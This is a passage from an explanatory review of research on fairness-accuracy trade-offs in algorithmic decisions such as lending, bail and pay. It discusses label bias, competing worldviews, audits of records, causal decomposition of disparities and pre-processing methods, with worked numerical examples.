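Cooper and Abrams object that treating fairness and accuracy as competing goals in an optimisation problem assumes from the start that they conflict. They find three other assumptions in research on the trade-off: that fairness means equality, that researchers can judge a decision without considering its past or future, and that collecting more data about marginalised people is an acceptable remedy.

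They give affirmative action as an example of fairness without strict equality. A university that compares test scores point for point treats applicants equally, but the scores may be less informative about applicants from marginalised groups.

They also argue that if past discrimination shaped the labels, measured accuracy is partly agreement with that discrimination. The trade-off is then between fairness and unfairness, which they call tautological. They point out that Corbett-Davies and colleagues assumed policymakers want the best immediate results, so the Broward County estimates leave out any effect that detaining someone has on later arrests.

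In the earlier paper *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, Cooper (2020) judged that collecting extra data on disadvantaged mortgage applicants would almost certainly be unfair, but might be more tolerable in health care. Both papers recommend that researchers state their moral assumptions and check whether their conclusions still hold when those assumptions change, as they would with mathematical assumptions.

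Favier and colleagues call the ethical reading of the trade-off self-contradictory and the drop in accuracy only a "numerical fact". They argue that anyone who corrects a dataset for bias has already decided that the data are flawed, and so shouldn't expect a corrected model to match those data or treat a mismatch as a loss of quality.

This is convincing when the reason for intervening is that the labels are wrong. But a lender may believe that every label is right and still want equal approval rates because it considers the gap unjust. For that lender, measured accuracy is still a good guide to how many loans will fail, and it can consistently ask how much accuracy it would lose by equalizing approval rates. Cooper and Abrams's charge of tautology has the same limit, so deciding whether it applies to a particular dataset requires finding out how far the labels can be trusted.

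### Two worldviews

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two assumptions people make when they can't observe the truth. "What you see is what you get" means the records describe people correctly, apart from small errors. "We're all equal" means the groups hardly differ in the quality that matters, so a large gap in the records must come from how someone measured it. If a college wrongly assumes that two groups of applicants are equal, it will turn away members of the stronger group in favour of less able members of the other.

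Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, match each worldview to a fairness criterion. They object to "disparity amplification", where the gap in a model's positive decisions is larger than the true gap between the groups. If the groups are truly equal, any gap counts as amplification, so the model must satisfy demographic parity. If the records are correct, equalized odds is enough, because it keeps the gap in decisions no larger than the gap in base rates, which predictive parity does not guarantee.

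In the loan example with four risk levels, the most accurate rule approves 50 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B, a gap of 25 points. The recorded base rates differ by 20 points, so the rule widens the difference between the groups even if every record is correct.

Both worldviews can be false, since biased records may exaggerate a real difference. If the true gap in the loan population were 8 points, the lender would have to reduce its approval gap to 8 points. Yeom and Tschantz think neither worldview is likely to be exactly true, and they propose a test that can be adjusted for how biased the data are. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that disputes over whether to compare groups or similar individuals also stem from different worldviews.

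Poe and El Mestari reply that nobody can observe the truth behind the records, and that a decision-maker may care about loan default itself rather than abstract creditworthiness. This objection is reasonable for loans if the default records are accurate. It is weaker for courts, which want to prevent crimes but have records only of arrests.

### Why the records can't decide

If the records show that 48 percent of applicants in group B with certain features repaid, that may be the true rate, or the true rate may be 80 percent, with two fifths of the repayers wrongly listed as defaulters. Both possibilities would produce the same data, so a larger sample won't help tell them apart. If the rate of mistakes can vary with people's features, the records are equally consistent with any true repayment rate above the recorded one.

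Researchers can rule out some accounts by assuming that mistakes don't depend on people's features, as in Favier and colleagues' example of men and women with different degrees. This approach also works when people are missing from the data if fair data would give people with the same features equal chances, but not if fair data would only have equal base rates.

But real mistakes often depend on features, as when an employer rejects candidates with foreign-sounding names more often than candidates from the same country with common names. The tests also assume what fair data look like, which is often what people disagree about.

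Better evidence has to come from outside the records. A lender could check a random sample of them against bank statements. If 200 of group B's 700 recorded defaulters had actually repaid, a check of 100 of the 700 would find about 29 mistakes. If the check found none, the lender could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of the 700 labels, or about 21, were wrong. The lender would need to check recorded repayers and group A in the same way.

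Later outcomes can also help, as they did when Blattner and Nelson checked whether rejected mortgage applicants defaulted on other debts. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* defines the fairness-accuracy frontier using "ideal labels", which include the unseen outcomes of people the lender refused. Approving a small random share of these people would reveal some of those outcomes. The lender would lose money on those who defaulted, and the experiment wouldn't correct mistakes in recording who repaid.

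None of these methods works equally well everywhere. A court could hardly detain people at random, and following released defendants for longer would still reveal only the crimes that police detect. Alvarez (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes another difficulty with text labels, which usually come from a majority vote among annotators. Some researchers now keep the separate opinions because they consider the disagreement meaningful, in which case there may be no single true label for an audit to find.

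### When the gap is real but unjust

Suppose an audit confirms that 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B repay their loans, and that past discrimination caused the difference by leaving group B with less money. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal" for such cases. On this reading, the groups differ, but for reasons outside people's control, so decisions should treat them as equal.

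Yeom and Tschantz note that the mathematics is the same under both readings. The consequences differ, because if the records are right, the 200 extra loans that parity gives group B will default. The lender loses money, and Yeom and Tschantz cite research by Liu and colleagues showing that a default can harm the borrower too. In this case, fairer decisions really do serve their purpose less well, at least in the short term.

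With perfect prediction, equal opportunity would not require those loans. But someone who objects to the cause of the gap may not accept 300 loans for group B and 500 for group A.

Cooper and Abrams would consider longer-term effects, since refusing credit today may keep group B poor. Whether extra loans would help is an empirical question that depends partly on how much harm defaults cause.

How much the fairer policy sacrifices also depends on the purpose of the decision. Friedler and colleagues describe one college that admits students for what they have achieved by the time they apply, so a real gap in achievement counts. Another aims to be a social equaliser and admit applicants from different classes at about the same rate. If the second college takes students with lower predicted grades, it gives up some academic performance but achieves its purpose. A lender that wants its money back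 can't justify lending to riskier applicants in the same way.

### Dividing the loss by cause

Someone may object to pay differences caused directly by an applicant's sex but accept those that come from education. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish three kinds of difference and calculate how much accuracy a model loses by removing each. Sex can affect pay directly, or indirectly by changing something else, such as education. The third kind, which they call spurious, arises when sex is associated with pay but doesn't affect it, for instance if the men in a dataset happen to be older.

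Their simplest example has only the first two:

W = βX + individual variation

pay = αX + γW + noise

Here X is 1 for men and 0 for women, in equal numbers, and W is education. The direct effect is α and the indirect effect is βγ. If α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 2, men earn 4 more on average, half of it through each pathway. If the individual variation in education has a variance of 1, removing both effects raises the mean squared error by 12. (The paper's printed formula gives 10, apparently because it halves one term by mistake.)

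How this loss divides between the pathways depends on which one the model removes first:

| | Loss from removing the direct effect | Loss from removing the indirect effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect removed first | 2 | 10 |
| Indirect effect removed first | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 8 |

The two effects push pay in the same direction, so removing both adds more error than the sum of removing each alone, and the extra 4 is attributed to whichever is removed second. Plečko and Bareinboim average over every order, which is equivalent to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. The average is a sensible convention, but other conventions would give different figures.

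Another 4 of the 12 comes from differences in education between people of the same sex. To remove the indirect effect in this example, the model has to ignore education altogether, so it loses these differences too. It could keep them by comparing each person with others of the same sex, but then it would be using sex directly.

Plečko and Bareinboim predicted salaries from 2018 American census data and removed three effects of sex from the predictions. None of the removals improved accuracy. Removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most, while removing the direct effect narrowed the gap between men's and women's predicted salaries the most for each unit of accuracy lost. From this and two other datasets, they concluded that fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension".

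The analysis assumes that the data include every important common cause, and it depends on which pathways the researchers can see. If men and women differ in some unrecorded aspect of their experience that affects pay, its influence will appear as a direct effect of sex. The study also measured accuracy against the salaries people actually received. If employers underpaid women, a tool that corrected this would match past salaries less well but could still be better at setting fair ones.

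Equal averages can also hide a direct effect. If the direct effect of being a man on pay (α) were 2 and the effect through education (βγ) were −2, men and women would earn the same on average even though employers paid men more than equally educated women. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves that training a model to equalise average outcomes is almost never enough to control the separate causal effects.

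### A fictitious world without discrimination

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, by Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, reaches almost the opposite conclusion by measuring accuracy in a fictitious world where a protected attribute such as race has no effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. Base rates in that world are therefore equal across groups, and a model trained there can satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at the same time.

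To approximate this world, the methods adjust the outcomes and replace each value that race may have affected. In one method, a Black applicant whose debt ranks at the 30th percentile among Black applicants gets the 30th-percentile debt of white applicants. Unlike the model that had to ignore education, these methods keep the differences between individuals within a group.

Leininger and colleagues ran 25 simulations in which they knew what the fictitious world looked like. They trained models on ordinary data with increasingly strong penalties for unequal predictions. The fairer models did worse on ordinary test data but better on data from the fictitious world. They also did better on test data adjusted with either of the researchers' two methods.

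They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, where lenders had approved 67.9 percent of white applicants and 48.6 percent of Black applicants. With models trained and tested on adjusted data, the gap in positive predictions fell from about 19 points to about 1, while AUC went from 0.716 to 0.712 or 0.713. The AUC figures come from different test sets, so they don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose.

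The method requires a correct causal diagram that includes every important common cause. It also assumes that the whole gap comes from historical discrimination or biased data. After the outcomes are adjusted to remove the gap, a model with equal predictions will tend to match them better. The better match shows that the adjustment worked as intended, but not that the adjusted outcomes are true.

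Plečko and Bareinboim measured accuracy against recorded outcomes, and Leininger and colleagues against adjusted ones, so their results don't contradict each other. Which measure is better depends on where the gap came from. If it came from biased records, the adjusted outcomes may be closer to what really happened. If past discrimination left people poorer, the adjusted outcomes describe what might have happened under a fairer history, and a lender who relied on them would make loans that people can't repay today. The Wisconsin data can't show which case applies, because they record whether a lender approved each loan but not whether the borrower repaid it.
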